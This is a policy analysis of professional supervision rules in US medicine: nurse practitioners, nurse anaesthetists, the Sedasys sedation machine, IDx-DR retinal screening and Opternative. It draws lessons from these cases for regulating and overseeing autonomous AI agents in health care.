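Chan and Chen compared unsupervised nurse practitioners with physicians, not with supervised nurse practitioners, so their study can't show what a supervisor would have added. Chan made this point in an interview with the AMA, Smith's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* (2026). He said that the effect of a state allowing independent practice is a different question from the effect of a patient seeing one profession instead of the other. He also said he would like someone to study whether supervision narrows the gap between the two professions.

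The VA studies, even taken together, don't show whether physician oversight improves nurse practitioners' care. Nurse practitioners matched physicians in VA primary care, where most of the data come from before 2017, when physicians still had oversight. They did worse than physicians in emergency departments after the oversight ended, but emergency patients are sicker and their problems less predictable, so the setting could explain the whole difference. Chan and Chen also found that nurse practitioners' patients did no better when the physicians on duty alongside them were more skilled, which is some evidence against an effect of oversight. Working near a good physician is not the same as having one review your charts, but if informal help made a large difference, some sign of it should have appeared in that comparison.

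The most direct evidence comes from states that changed their laws. Chan and Chen call these findings "varied and somewhat mixed". Stange (2014) found that a larger supply of nurse practitioners had little effect on access or prices. Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that patients used more care after states let nurse practitioners practice independently, with some signs of better quality. Alexander and Schnell (2019) found better access and outcomes in mental health. A systematic review by Yang and colleagues (2021), cited by Morrell and colleagues, concluded that full practice laws increased access without lowering quality.

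In *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of full practice authority by choosing states that changed their rules abruptly. They used a national household survey to compare Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota with states that never granted it. Primary care visits to nurse practitioners rose slightly in the three states, but the estimate shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for local conditions such as income and the supply of clinicians. Total emergency visits did not differ significantly, and people's ability to carry out everyday activities, the main measure of health, hardly differed. Fitzpatrick and colleagues' claim that full practice authority "boosts access, utilization, and patient outcomes" is much stronger than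 their tables support.

A safer reading is that removing the requirement has caused no harm large enough for these studies to detect. A survey question about everyday activities, for example, would not pick up one extra hospitalisation in 400 emergency visits. Removing the requirement may also have changed little because the supervision it required was often minimal. Closer supervision might then have done more.

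### The case for physician-led teams and the reply

The AMA argues that nurse practitioners should work in physician-led teams, mainly because physicians have more training. *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED* (O'Reilly, 2026) gives a physician's clinical training as 10,000 to 16,000 hours and a nurse practitioner's as 500 to 720, not counting any earlier work as a nurse. The AMA's *Summary of studies on scope of practice* (2025) cites a survey of 3,946 family nurse practitioner students, 15% of whom had prescribed for an adult only once or twice during their training. These figures raise a reasonable concern about new graduates, but they are a weaker argument for career-long supervision requirements, which also cover nurse practitioners with twenty years' experience.

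The summary puts Chan and Chen's study first, which is fair for evidence about emergency care. It also relies on the Hattiesburg Clinic in Mississippi, which let nurse practitioners and physician assistants run their own lists of primary care patients. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, care from these clinicians cost $119 more per patient per month than care from physicians, and physicians did better on nine of ten quality measures. The clinic concluded that nurse practitioners and physician assistants should not work independently. But its nurse practitioners had collaborating physicians throughout, so if the figures are right, the gap persisted despite the arrangement the AMA recommends, at least in the form the clinic used.

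One study in the summary does address independence. It found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants were 20 times more likely to overprescribe opioids in states that let them prescribe the strongest ones independently. But the study used only one year of Medicare claims, so it can't rule out the many other differences between states as the cause. Chan and Chen found that the VA's unsupervised nurse practitioners were less likely than physicians to prescribe opioids.

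AANP replies by citing the many studies that find equal results. Most of these studies answer only the first question, and many of the nurse practitioners in them worked with or under physicians. AANP's literature review collects favourable studies, as the AMA's collects unfavourable ones. The nurses' better argument may be that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the rule. Supervision costs money and takes physicians' time, and nobody has shown that the usual agreement makes patients safer. A third of the nurses in Martin and Alexander's survey said the terms of their agreement significantly restricted their care of patients. Fees were more common in rural areas, where physicians are scarcest.

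Both sides have money at stake. The AMA's Scope of Practice Partnership has given out $5.7 million in grants to fight wider scope of practice for other professions. Independence from physicians would free nurse practitioners from fees and let them open their own clinics. By 2017 they had the support of the Federal Trade Commission, the American Hospital Association and the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Charting Nursing's Future (2017). Hospitals have a financial reason to prefer nurse practitioners, who earn about half a physician's salary. But Chan and Chen calculated that giving nurse practitioners a quarter of the patients in VA emergency departments would cost $129 million a year more than using only physicians, even after accounting for the lower wages.

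The federal government now also favours independent practice. Its Rural Health Transformation Program rewards states that expand what nurse practitioners may do, and NCSBN (2026) reported that New Jersey and Tennessee had committed to full practice authority.

### Applying the model to AI

Morrell and colleagues proposed treating autonomous AI as a "physician extender", a category that includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They thought device regulation alone would miss too many problems. The FDA estimates that only 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices are reported, and patients who use an AI without a clinician are poorly placed to notice its mistakes. A physician overseeing the product could notice them and step in before some of them caused harm.

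The proposal has three levels, modeled on the three kinds of state rules for nurse practitioners. The FDA would assign each product a level based on its risk, the quality of its supporting evidence, and how well its test data represent the patients it will treat.

| Rules for nurse practitioners | Equivalent for AI | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Full practice | The product works without a physician, within the uses the FDA has permitted | Non-serious conditions |
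| Reduced practice | A physician signs a "collaborative protocol", chooses which functions to switch on and decides how much to check | Serious conditions |
| Restricted practice | A physician reviews every decision before it takes effect | Critical conditions |

If an AI diagnosed ear infections and prescribed antibiotics under a collaborative protocol, the physician might review every tenth prescription and every prescription for a child. At the strictest level, the physician would review them all. Overseeing physicians would have to work at the practice that uses the AI, specialise in the relevant field and be trained to oversee the AI. If something went wrong, a state medical board could revoke the protocol or bar the physician from signing another. Morrell and colleagues expected that an overseeing physician might be liable for the AI's mistakes, while the developer and the institution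 would probably be liable for a product that worked alone.

The most useful part of the proposal is that it grades oversight by risk and loosens it as evidence builds up. The protocols would also be much more specific than many nurse practitioners' agreements. But Morrell and colleagues never explain why the overseer must be a physician. They give nurse practitioners no part in overseeing AI, despite citing evidence that they can practise safely on their own. A nurse practitioner who runs an independent clinic in Massachusetts could treat an ear infection herself but would need to find a physician before an AI could treat one under a collaborative protocol. The market in signatures that Martin and Alexander documented could extend to software.

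### How far the analogy holds

A state can infer quite a lot from a nurse practitioner's licence. Its holder has trained with patients and passed exams, and someone who can manage high blood pressure will usually also notice that a patient is confused or short of breath. An AI has no comparable training record, and a good score on one task is a poor guide to how it will perform on another. Hours of experience are also a poor measure of an AI's competence. An agent holding 30 conversations at once would pass New Jersey's 5,000-hour threshold in a week, and the next software update might change how it behaves. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA reconsider a product's level after an unplanned update that gave it a new intended use, but an update that made it worse at its existing job might not trigger that review.

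A nurse practitioner who prescribes recklessly can lose her licence and livelihood, and knowing this may make her more careful. Because software has no livelihood to lose, any deterrent has to work on the company or the overseeing physician. Revoking one clinic's protocol would stop the AI there but leave identical copies running elsewhere.

When clinics use identical copies of an agent, some errors become more dangerous but also easier to find. Suppose an agent mishandles a drug combination that appears in one in 1,000 prescription renewals, and a physician checks every tenth renewal and always recognises the mistake when it is in the sample. After the mistake has happened *n* times, the chance that the physician has caught it is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which passes 90% at the twenty-second occurrence. A clinic with 1,000 renewals a month would take almost two years to reach 90%. A hundred such clinics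 that pooled their reviews would take about a week, and one correction would then fix the problem in all of them. Pooling helps much less with a hundred nurse practitioners, because each makes different mistakes. Morrell and colleagues propose a separate physician at each clinic, which would lose much of the benefit of sampled review for software unless someone combined the findings.

An AI agent can also be given tests that no nurse practitioner would agree to take. Morrell and colleagues mention monitoring in which a developer retests a system on past cases, alters the data to see whether its answers change, and deliberately tries to make it fail. A state could require thousands of such cases before an agent renewed its first prescription, and again after every update. But old records have gaps. If nobody recorded that a patient had started taking ibuprofen, retesting the agent on her case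 won't show whether it would have asked about new medications.

For the same reason, a state could measure what supervision adds much more easily for an AI agent than for nurse practitioners. It could randomly assign the agent's renewals in equal thirds to prior review by physicians, prior review by pharmacists or no prior review, then have an independent panel count the dangerous prescriptions that reached patients in each group.

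## Anaesthesia: nurse anaesthetists and the Sedasys sedation machine

Nobody has run an experiment of that kind in anaesthesia, where nurses and physicians have argued over supervision for decades. But anaesthesia, unlike the dispute over nurse practitioners, has a precedent involving a machine. In 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys, which let a gastroenterologist and a nurse sedate patients with a drug whose label reserved it for people trained in general anaesthesia. The approval required someone with that training to be on site. The manufacturer abandoned the machine three years later.

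### Medicare's supervision rule

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays hospitals only if they meet certain conditions. Remaley (2023), a health care lawyer, explains that one condition requires either an anaesthesiologist or the practitioner performing the operation to supervise a nurse anaesthetist and to be "immediately available". A surgeon can therefore be the supervisor while operating, even though surgeons usually know less about anaesthesia than the nurse does. In practice, surgeons mostly defer to the person giving the anaesthetic.

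Medicare's administrators proposed in 1997 to leave physician supervision of nurse anaesthetists to state law, because they had found little evidence for the federal requirement. Anaesthesiologists objected. In January 2001 the agency issued a final rule changing the requirement, but it withdrew the rule that November. The replacement, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001), kept physician supervision but let a state's governor opt out.

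A state opts out when its governor submits a letter. According to the American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology's *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026), the governor must attest that they have consulted the state's boards of medicine and nursing, and that the opt-out is in citizens' best interests and consistent with state law. The federal agency does not check the reasoning, and the opt-out takes effect on submission. Montana opted out in January 2004, opted back in under a new governor in May 2005 and opted out again a month later. By July 2026, when Vermont and Ohio joined, 27 states and Guam had opted out. Utah's opt-out covers only certain small and rural hospitals.

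An opt-out removes only Medicare's condition, so state law and hospital policy can still require supervision. The two professions describe state law differently. The nurse anaesthetists' association counts 33 states that do not require physician supervision or direction, even in their hospital licensing rules. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2026), which represents the physicians, promoted an article in which one of its officials called opting out a "failed experiment" and asserted that nearly all states require "supervision or other oversight".

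Both counts could be right, because physicians can include under "other oversight" arrangements that nurses can call the end of supervision. Becker's ASC's *More states are changing up CRNA supervision laws* reports that an Ohio law which took effect in June 2026 replaced supervision with collaboration, and that the collaborator may be a physician, a dentist or a podiatrist.

### What happened to patients when states opted out

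Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, analysed 481,440 surgical hospital stays from a 5% sample of Medicare patients between 1999 and 2005. They compared nurse anaesthetists working without an anaesthesiologist, anaesthesiologists working alone, and teams of the two, and adjusted for the patient's age, sex and race and the complexity of the procedure. By the end of that period, fourteen states had opted out of Medicare's requirement that physicians supervise nurse anaesthetists.

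Dulisse and Cromwell compared patients of nurses working without an anaesthesiologist in the opt-out states with patients of anaesthesiologists working alone in states that had not opted out. The nurses' patients had 0.65 times the odds of dying in hospital before the opt-out and 0.69 times the odds after it, a change that was not statistically significant. Their relative odds of a complication also barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81. Dulisse and Cromwell recommended that Medicare drop its supervision requirement in every state.

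The study's data support a narrower conclusion. The share of operations in which a nurse worked without an anaesthesiologist rose from 17.6% to 22.5% in the opt-out states, and by about as much in the other states. If opting out did not change who gave the anaesthetic, a steady death rate is weak evidence about the effects of unsupervised practice. The billing data also could not show whether a surgeon was supervising, so the study did not compare supervised nurses with unsupervised ones. The opt-out states also had lower death rates to begin with, for reasons the adjustment did not capture. The nurse anaesthetists' association paid for the study.

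Research from the other side has similar problems. *Assessing the impact of state "opt-out" policy* (Schneider, Ohsfeldt and colleagues, 2017) found that opting out did not improve access to surgery, although better access had been most governors' main reason for opting out. Two earlier studies by a different group had also found no effect on access. But Schneider and colleagues, one of whom worked for the anaesthesiologists' society, also estimated that opting out raised the cost of a surgical hospital stay by $1,815. That is hard to believe, because a policy that hardly changed who gave anaesthetics should not have made whole hospital stays so much more expensive. Some other difference between the states seems a more likely cause.

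Some studies find more deaths when no anaesthesiologist directs the care. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a British review, calls the American evidence contradictory and says the true effect is almost impossible to establish because it is difficult to adjust for differences between patients. Medicare announced in 2001 that a federal research agency would compare outcomes in the two groups of states. As far as the nurse anaesthetists' association knew in July 2026, the agency had not started.

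The supervision requirement has stayed in force for a quarter of a century in 23 states and lapsed in the rest, but no one has shown how it affects patients. Sedasys received much closer scrutiny than the requirement did.

### How Sedasys worked

Americans having a colonoscopy usually get one of two kinds of sedation. A nurse gives midazolam and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction, or an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist gives propofol. Propofol acts and wears off quickly, but a little too much can take a patient from drowsiness to general anaesthesia, in which breathing may stop, and there is no antidote.

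The label's restriction became valuable to both anaesthesia professions. According to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*, anaesthesia services took part in 16.7% of outpatient colonoscopies in the United States in 2006 and 58.1% in 2015, at considerable expense and with little effect on the quality of the procedures. Other countries are less strict about who gives propofol. *Autonomous Nervous Response During Sedation in Colonoscopy* reports that German clinicians use it in 97% of sedated colonoscopies, and describes propofol sedation by nurses as safe and widely accepted.

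Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed Sedasys so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could give propofol without an anaesthesia professional in the room. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the machine tracked the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also checked whether the patient was responsive by playing a sound and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze.

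The nurse entered a dose rate, at first no higher than 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or about 5 mg a minute for a 70 kg patient. Sedasys calculated an initial dose, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the nurse's chosen rate. The nurse could raise the rate, but had to wait three minutes between increases, and the machine limited the increases according to how the patient responded to the handset. For a moment of discomfort, the nurse could press a button to give an extra dose, 17.5 mg for the same patient, at most once every 90 seconds.

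If the patient's blood oxygen fell below 96%, Sedasys increased the flow of supplementary oxygen. At 92% it sounded a yellow alarm, paused the propofol and resumed at a lower rate once the patient had recovered. If oxygen fell further or breathing stopped, it sounded a red alarm and stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. Even then, a clinician could override the machine and press the button for an extra dose.

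Sedasys could reduce or stop the drug by itself, but only a person could increase it. It had much less freedom than an AI agent that decides whether to renew a prescription.

### The trial and the FDA's refusal

Ethicon tested the machine in a trial of 1,000 patients at eight American centres in 2007. The researchers randomly assigned 496 patients to Sedasys and 504 to their centre's usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The earlier feasibility studies, which anaesthesiologists attended, had gone well enough for this trial to go ahead without them.

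The main outcome combined how far, how long and how often a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. For example, a patient who spent 30 seconds five points below the threshold would score 150.

| Outcome | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average low-oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Colonoscopy patients with an episode of low oxygen | 5% | 15% |
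| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Physicians' satisfaction, colonoscopy (out of 100) | 92 | 76 |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 (2.4%) | 5 (1.0%) |

The low-oxygen result was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy, an examination of the oesophagus and stomach. Two centres had far worse scores than the others in both groups, but the colonoscopy result still held when the FDA excluded them in its review.

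The problem was the 12 Sedasys patients in the last row of the table, some of whom did not respond properly even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. The difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance on a simple test. None of the 496 Sedasys patients died or was admitted to hospital, but a group that size is too small to rule out a death rate as high as about one in 165. The trial also compared Sedasys with an older form of sedation, not with propofol given by an anaesthesia professional, so it could not show whether the machine was as safe as the people it would replace.

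An FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 in May 2009 for approving Sedasys with conditions, but the FDA refused approval in 2010. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal, according to Becker's ASC's *J&J's Ethicon Endo-Surgery Receives Canadian, European Approval for Computer-Assisted Sedation System*. Canadian and European regulators approved the machine, also in 2010.

The FDA saw the episodes of deep sedation as a reason not to let more kinds of clinician give propofol. Ethicon had offered to train the machine's users to handle such episodes, but had not tested whether the training worked. The trial had shown that the machine usually kept patients safe, and the FDA reasonably wanted to know what the nurse and gastroenterologist would do when it didn't.

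### The terms of approval

Ethicon appealed, and the FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013. The approval covered sedation no deeper than moderate, for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy in adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. One member of the team had to look after the sedation and do nothing else during the procedure.

That person also needed special training. The International Society of Anaesthetic Pharmacology developed online lessons and five simulated emergencies, so specialists in anaesthesia decided what the newcomers had to know, which gave them what Abbott calls intellectual jurisdiction. Some hospitals make a similar arrangement without a machine. *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non-anesthesiologist-administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* describes a hospital where gastroenterologists could give propofol after a lecture from an anaesthesiologist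 and a test. The hospital's chief of anaesthesiology approved and oversaw the programme.

The most consequential condition required a practitioner trained in general anaesthesia to be "immediately available", which the FDA defined as on site and able to respond to an emergency. Ethicon had to write this requirement into its contract with every facility.

Medicare uses the same phrase for a nurse anaesthetist's supervisor, but it requires that supervisor to be a physician, whereas the FDA required the emergency backup for Sedasys to have training in anaesthesia. Under Medicare's rule, a gastroenterologist performing a colonoscopy could supervise a nurse anaesthetist giving propofol. Under the FDA's rule, the nurse anaesthetist could serve as the backup for Sedasys, but the gastroenterologist could not. The FDA's rule is easier to defend, because a patient who has stopped breathing needs someone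 who can open an airway.

The anaesthesiologists' society had argued that a machine could not match the care and diligence of a trained professional. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) says the society dropped its opposition once the machine was restricted to routine procedures such as colonoscopy. That restriction cannot fully explain the society's change of position, because Ethicon had tested Sedasys only on colonoscopies and upper endoscopies since 2005. The main changes between the refusal and the approval were the outside training programme and the anaesthesia professional on site, both of which left the society's members with a role.

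### Why it failed

Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and four hospitals were using it by the middle of 2015. Johnson & Johnson abandoned it in March 2016. The company told Outpatient Surgery that it wanted to concentrate on products with higher growth (*Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*). That is a reason for a large company to drop a product that sells badly, but it doesn't explain the poor sales.

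Many accounts blame the anaesthesiologists for Sedasys's failure. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a federal summary, lists their society's opposition first among the causes and advises companies not to develop such products without the support of expert groups. The opposition may well have contributed to the delay before 2013, but it explains less well what happened afterwards, when the society had reportedly stopped objecting. Anaesthesiologists could still have advised their hospitals against buying the machine, but these accounts do not name a hospital where that happened.

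Mahmoud and Mason, two anaesthesiologists, instead blame the product. In *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (2018), they write that Sedasys could lower the dose but not raise it, was too slow for the fast turnover of upper endoscopy, and could not satisfy patients and physicians because the FDA allowed only moderate sedation. Their profession had an interest in the outcome, but the FDA's description of the machine largely supports their account. The initial dose alone took three minutes, and the average procedure in the feasibility studies lasted less than seven minutes.

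Satisfaction scores in the trial were high, but physicians there were comparing Sedasys with midazolam. By the time it went on sale, many physicians were used to having propofol given by an anaesthesia professional, who could sedate the patient more deeply and respond at once if the patient stirred. Sedasys offered them less than they already had, so they would have needed a good financial reason to adopt it.

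Engadget put the cost of sedation at $2,000 per procedure with an anaesthesia professional and $150 to $200 with Sedasys. That comparison leaves out the cost of the anaesthesia professional who had to be on site. Suppose an anaesthesia professional costs a clinic $3,000 a day, each procedure room handles ten patients a day, and Sedasys costs $150 per patient.

| Arrangement | Cost of sedation per patient |
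|---|---|
| An anaesthesia professional in every room | $300 |
| Sedasys with nobody on standby | $150 |
| Sedasys with one professional on standby for four rooms | $225 |
| Sedasys with one professional on standby for one room | $450 |

With these invented figures, the condition halves a four-room clinic's saving and turns a one-room clinic's saving into a loss. A hospital that already had anaesthesia staff nearby could comply more cheaply, though it might have less reason to want the machine.

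Ethicon also began recalling the machine in May 2015, seven months after launch, because some users' disinfectants were damaging the plastic of the control unit, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*.

The best-supported explanation for Sedasys's commercial failure is that it offered shallower sedation than its main competitor, and the conditions on its use removed much of the saving that might have compensated for this. Direct evidence is limited because Johnson & Johnson has not published its sales figures or its customers' reasons. Professional resistance probably had its greatest effect by influencing those conditions, but the FDA had its own clinical reasons for imposing them.

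### The person who had to be on site

The four questions about supervision requirements help to separate the safety case for this condition from its effect on the market.

The condition broadly reflected clinical risk. The FDA barred sicker patients from the machine and required a backup person on site for the rest because the trial had found unexpectedly deep sedation. But the backup requirement was the same for every permitted patient, whether a healthy 30-year-old having a five-minute endoscopy or a 75-year-old with mild heart disease having a long colonoscopy.

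The FDA allowed both anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists to provide the backup, so it did not reserve the role for physicians. But it recognised only training in general anaesthesia, so an intensive care nurse who was excellent at rescuing patients who had stopped breathing would not have qualified, even though that was the skill the patient needed.

The duties were clearer than those in most nurse practitioners' collaborative agreements. The professional had to be on site and come when called, but did not have to approve doses or sign records. The FDA did not specify how many machines one person could cover or how quickly that person had to arrive. Those details would have determined how safe the arrangement was and how much it cost.

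Anaesthesia professionals stood to lose a paid procedure each time a clinic used Sedasys, and the FDA's condition guaranteed that some of them would still be needed. But the FDA earned nothing from anaesthesia, and deep sedation did occur.

The FDA required someone close by who could get a patient breathing again, which addressed the airway risk. It also required that person to be an anaesthesia professional, whatever the nurse and gastroenterologist had been trained to do, and this removed the saving. In 2013 the FDA had no good evidence that the training worked, so requiring both at first was sensible. It also planned to find out whether the second requirement was necessary.

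The FDA ordered two studies that could have led it to lift the condition. One would follow 866 patients and record whether users responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure to respond could keep the condition in place. The other would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue one. Two rescues, or one caused by poor training, would mean the study had failed.

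The FDA wanted to be confident that fewer than one patient in 1,000 needed rescuing. Even if the true rate had been one in 4,400, Sedasys would have had only about an even chance of passing the test. It would have needed a true rate of about one in 14,000 to have a 90% chance.

The studies also depended on sales, because Ethicon needed thousands of patients from ordinary clinics to get the condition lifted. Clinics had little reason to buy the machine while the condition still applied. The FDA lists both studies as terminated, so nobody found out whether a trained nurse and gastroenterologist could have managed without the person on site. A state that requires a clinician on standby for an AI agent could avoid this problem by paying for the clinician until the study is finished.

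## Eye care: an autonomous diagnosis with no specialist sign-off

The FDA let hospitals use Sedasys only with an anaesthesia professional on site. Five years later it authorised a machine that diagnoses an eye disease with no eye specialist on site, on call or checking the results. The main American association of ophthalmologists pressed Medicare's contractors to pay more for its use. At the same time, optometrists were fighting, successfully in South Carolina, an online vision test in which a licensed eye doctor decided on every prescription.

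### How IDx-DR works

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment can prevent much of the blindness it causes, but patients often have no symptoms at first, so guidelines recommend a yearly eye examination. Many people skip it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites research in which 50–60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had the yearly examination. The rate was only 30–40% in smaller health systems and low-income urban populations.

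IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, moves the test into the primary care office. A staff member takes two photographs of each retina. The software checks whether the pictures are clear enough, looks for specific signs of disease such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into a single result.

ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) gives the wording of a positive result as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional". After a negative result, the clinic should test again in 12 months. If the pictures are unreadable, the staff can retake them and, if necessary, widen the patient's pupils with eye drops. Anyone who still has no result should see an eye care provider. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, such a patient may have a cataract or a disease that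 threatens their sight.

A physician has to order the test, and under the FDA's warnings, physicians should review the results and advise patients about referral. But most primary care physicians have little practice reading retinal photographs, so legally requiring them to approve each diagnosis would do little to catch errors. They are more useful in getting patients to the eye clinic.

### The trial and the FDA's authorisation

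Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reported on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took pictures for the software after four hours of training. A professional photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers graded those pictures without seeing the software's results. Both methods produced a usable result for 819 patients.

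| | Software: positive | Software: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers found more than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Readers found mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The software detected 87% of the diseased patients (its sensitivity) and correctly called 90% of the others negative (its specificity). Specificity was 91% after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the researchers had deliberately recruited. Both sensitivity and specificity beat the targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA.

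Most of the software's mistakes were false alarms, which made up about a quarter of its positive results. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist but does not lead directly to treatment. The 25 missed patients are more worrying, although the software caught 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Ten of the 33 patients whose pictures it could not read had more than mild retinopathy, so the rule about referring them matters.

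Specialists miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. These results undermine the assumption that a specialist's approval would have caught most of the software's mistakes. They do not prove that the software is better, because the earlier studies had different patients. The company that makes IDx-DR also paid for the trial.

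In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine. In Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the agency's Malvina Eydelman noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor each year. The FDA also required a protocol specifying which software changes would need a new review.

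Results depend heavily on how clinics use the machine. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, where staff used no eye drops and were not allowed to retake pictures the software had rejected. Only 63% of patients got a result, compared with 96% in the American trial. When it gave a result, the software rated the disease as more severe than an ophthalmologist did in 41% of cases and as less severe in 5%. Overstating severity is fairly safe, but a clinic that worked this way would send many people to a specialist unnecessarily.

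### Use and follow-up

American clinics have had a billing code for autonomous retinal screening, 92229, since January 2021. Anthem's *Clinical UM Guideline* lists it beside two older codes for retinal photographs, one for remote review by clinical staff and one for interpretation by a physician or other qualified professional. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) put the national payment for the autonomous test at $40.28.

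Few clinics use it. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes an analysis of records from 62 American health care organisations. Between 2021 and 2023, only 0.09% of their patients with diabetes had an AI screening from any manufacturer, and the rate hardly rose. Use of the older billing codes, for images read by a person, nearly tripled. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but that figure does not show how often they use it.

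Patients seem more likely to reach a specialist after an AI screening. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues combined six studies in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026) and found that patients were 1.9 times as likely to attend their follow-up appointment after AI screening. Two of the studies used IDx-DR. In one, a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, 16 of the 25 whom the software referred went to an eye specialist, compared with 18 of the 83 who got an ordinary referral. This comparison favours the software, because the 25 knew that a test had found something and the 83 did not. In the other, 35.5% of patients attended within 90 days after an AI screening, compared with 12.0% after a person had graded their pictures remotely.

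Leigh and colleagues rate this evidence as low in certainty, partly because some clinics also phoned patients or sent reminders. A larger trial has since found an effect in the same direction. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that in Tanzania 35.9% of patients who needed a specialist saw one within eight weeks of AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. Most patients in the AI group still did not see a specialist in that time, and having a specialist sign off on the diagnosis would not have helped them.

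### Why specialists could live with it

IDx-DR checks for one disease, diabetic retinopathy, in people already diagnosed with diabetes. A trial of 900 people could therefore test everything it does, which would be impossible for an agent that handles any medical complaint. It also doesn't treat anyone, and patients who test positive see a human specialist, who can catch a false positive before it does harm.

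The referral rule also brings specialists work. Noridian, a Medicare contractor, says in its payment terms that a patient with retinopathy should be under an ophthalmologist's direct care. In *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code* (2021), the American Academy of Ophthalmology approved of contractors that paid about $55 for the test and criticised one that paid less than $30 in Ohio and Kentucky. It argued that low payments could slow patients' access, and noted that ophthalmologists who used the test themselves would be paid less.

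*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, says that the manufacturer takes on liability for mistakes by contract in place of the clinician, and calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional". The AMA also wants developers of autonomous AI to carry this liability. Without such a contract, family doctors would have good reason to refuse a machine whose diagnoses they cannot check.

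Sign-off gives a second person the chance to catch an error and gives the patient someone to hold responsible. Developer liability directly replaces only the second. It may still prevent errors, because a company that pays for missed diagnoses has a reason to improve the software and, unlike the family doctor, is able to. That incentive is weaker if mistakes are rarely discovered. A patient who gets a false negative may not lose any sight for years, and may then blame the diabetes. If the clinic has kept the retinal photographs, an expert can re-examine them. Liability also depends on the company still existing and having the money to pay.

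Checking a sample of negative results would find errors much sooner. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a model, evaluated in England's national screening programme, in which software does the first reading and people grade every positive case and review a random 10% of the negatives. Most of this grading does not need an ophthalmologist. The English programme uses trained graders at several levels and sets them a standard of more than 85% sensitivity, so their authority depends on measured performance.

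Such checks matter because software from different companies varies in accuracy. In a comparison of seven systems on the same photographs of American veterans' eyes, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. A state that accepted one product without specialist sign-off would have no reason to accept the next one on the same terms.

### The online vision test

Opternative, a Chicago company later renamed Visibly, sells a test of refractive error, the focusing problem that glasses and contact lenses correct. *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*, a South Carolina Supreme Court opinion available on FindLaw, describes the service. Users must be between 18 and 55 and have had a lens prescription before. They stand ten feet from a computer screen and answer questions about what they can see. For $35, they can send the results to an optometrist or ophthalmologist licensed in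 their state, who decides whether to write a prescription.

This is prior review by a specialist, which IDx-DR operates without. Optometrists objected that the specialist did not see everything a full examination would show. In *Patient Victory in South Carolina Decision To Dismiss Baseless Opternative Lawsuit* (2018), the American Optometric Association argued that Opternative's test fell below the standard of care because it could not diagnose diseases of the eye or the rest of the body. Opternative agrees that the test cannot do this and tells users to have a full examination every year.

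South Carolina's optometrists lobbied for a law against such tests, and the legislature passed one in May 2016. It forbids eye doctors to prescribe glasses or contact lenses based solely on refractive error or to have an automated test generate the prescription. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill, writing that it used health rules "to stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". The legislature overrode the veto by 98 votes to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate. Opternative left the state and sued that October.

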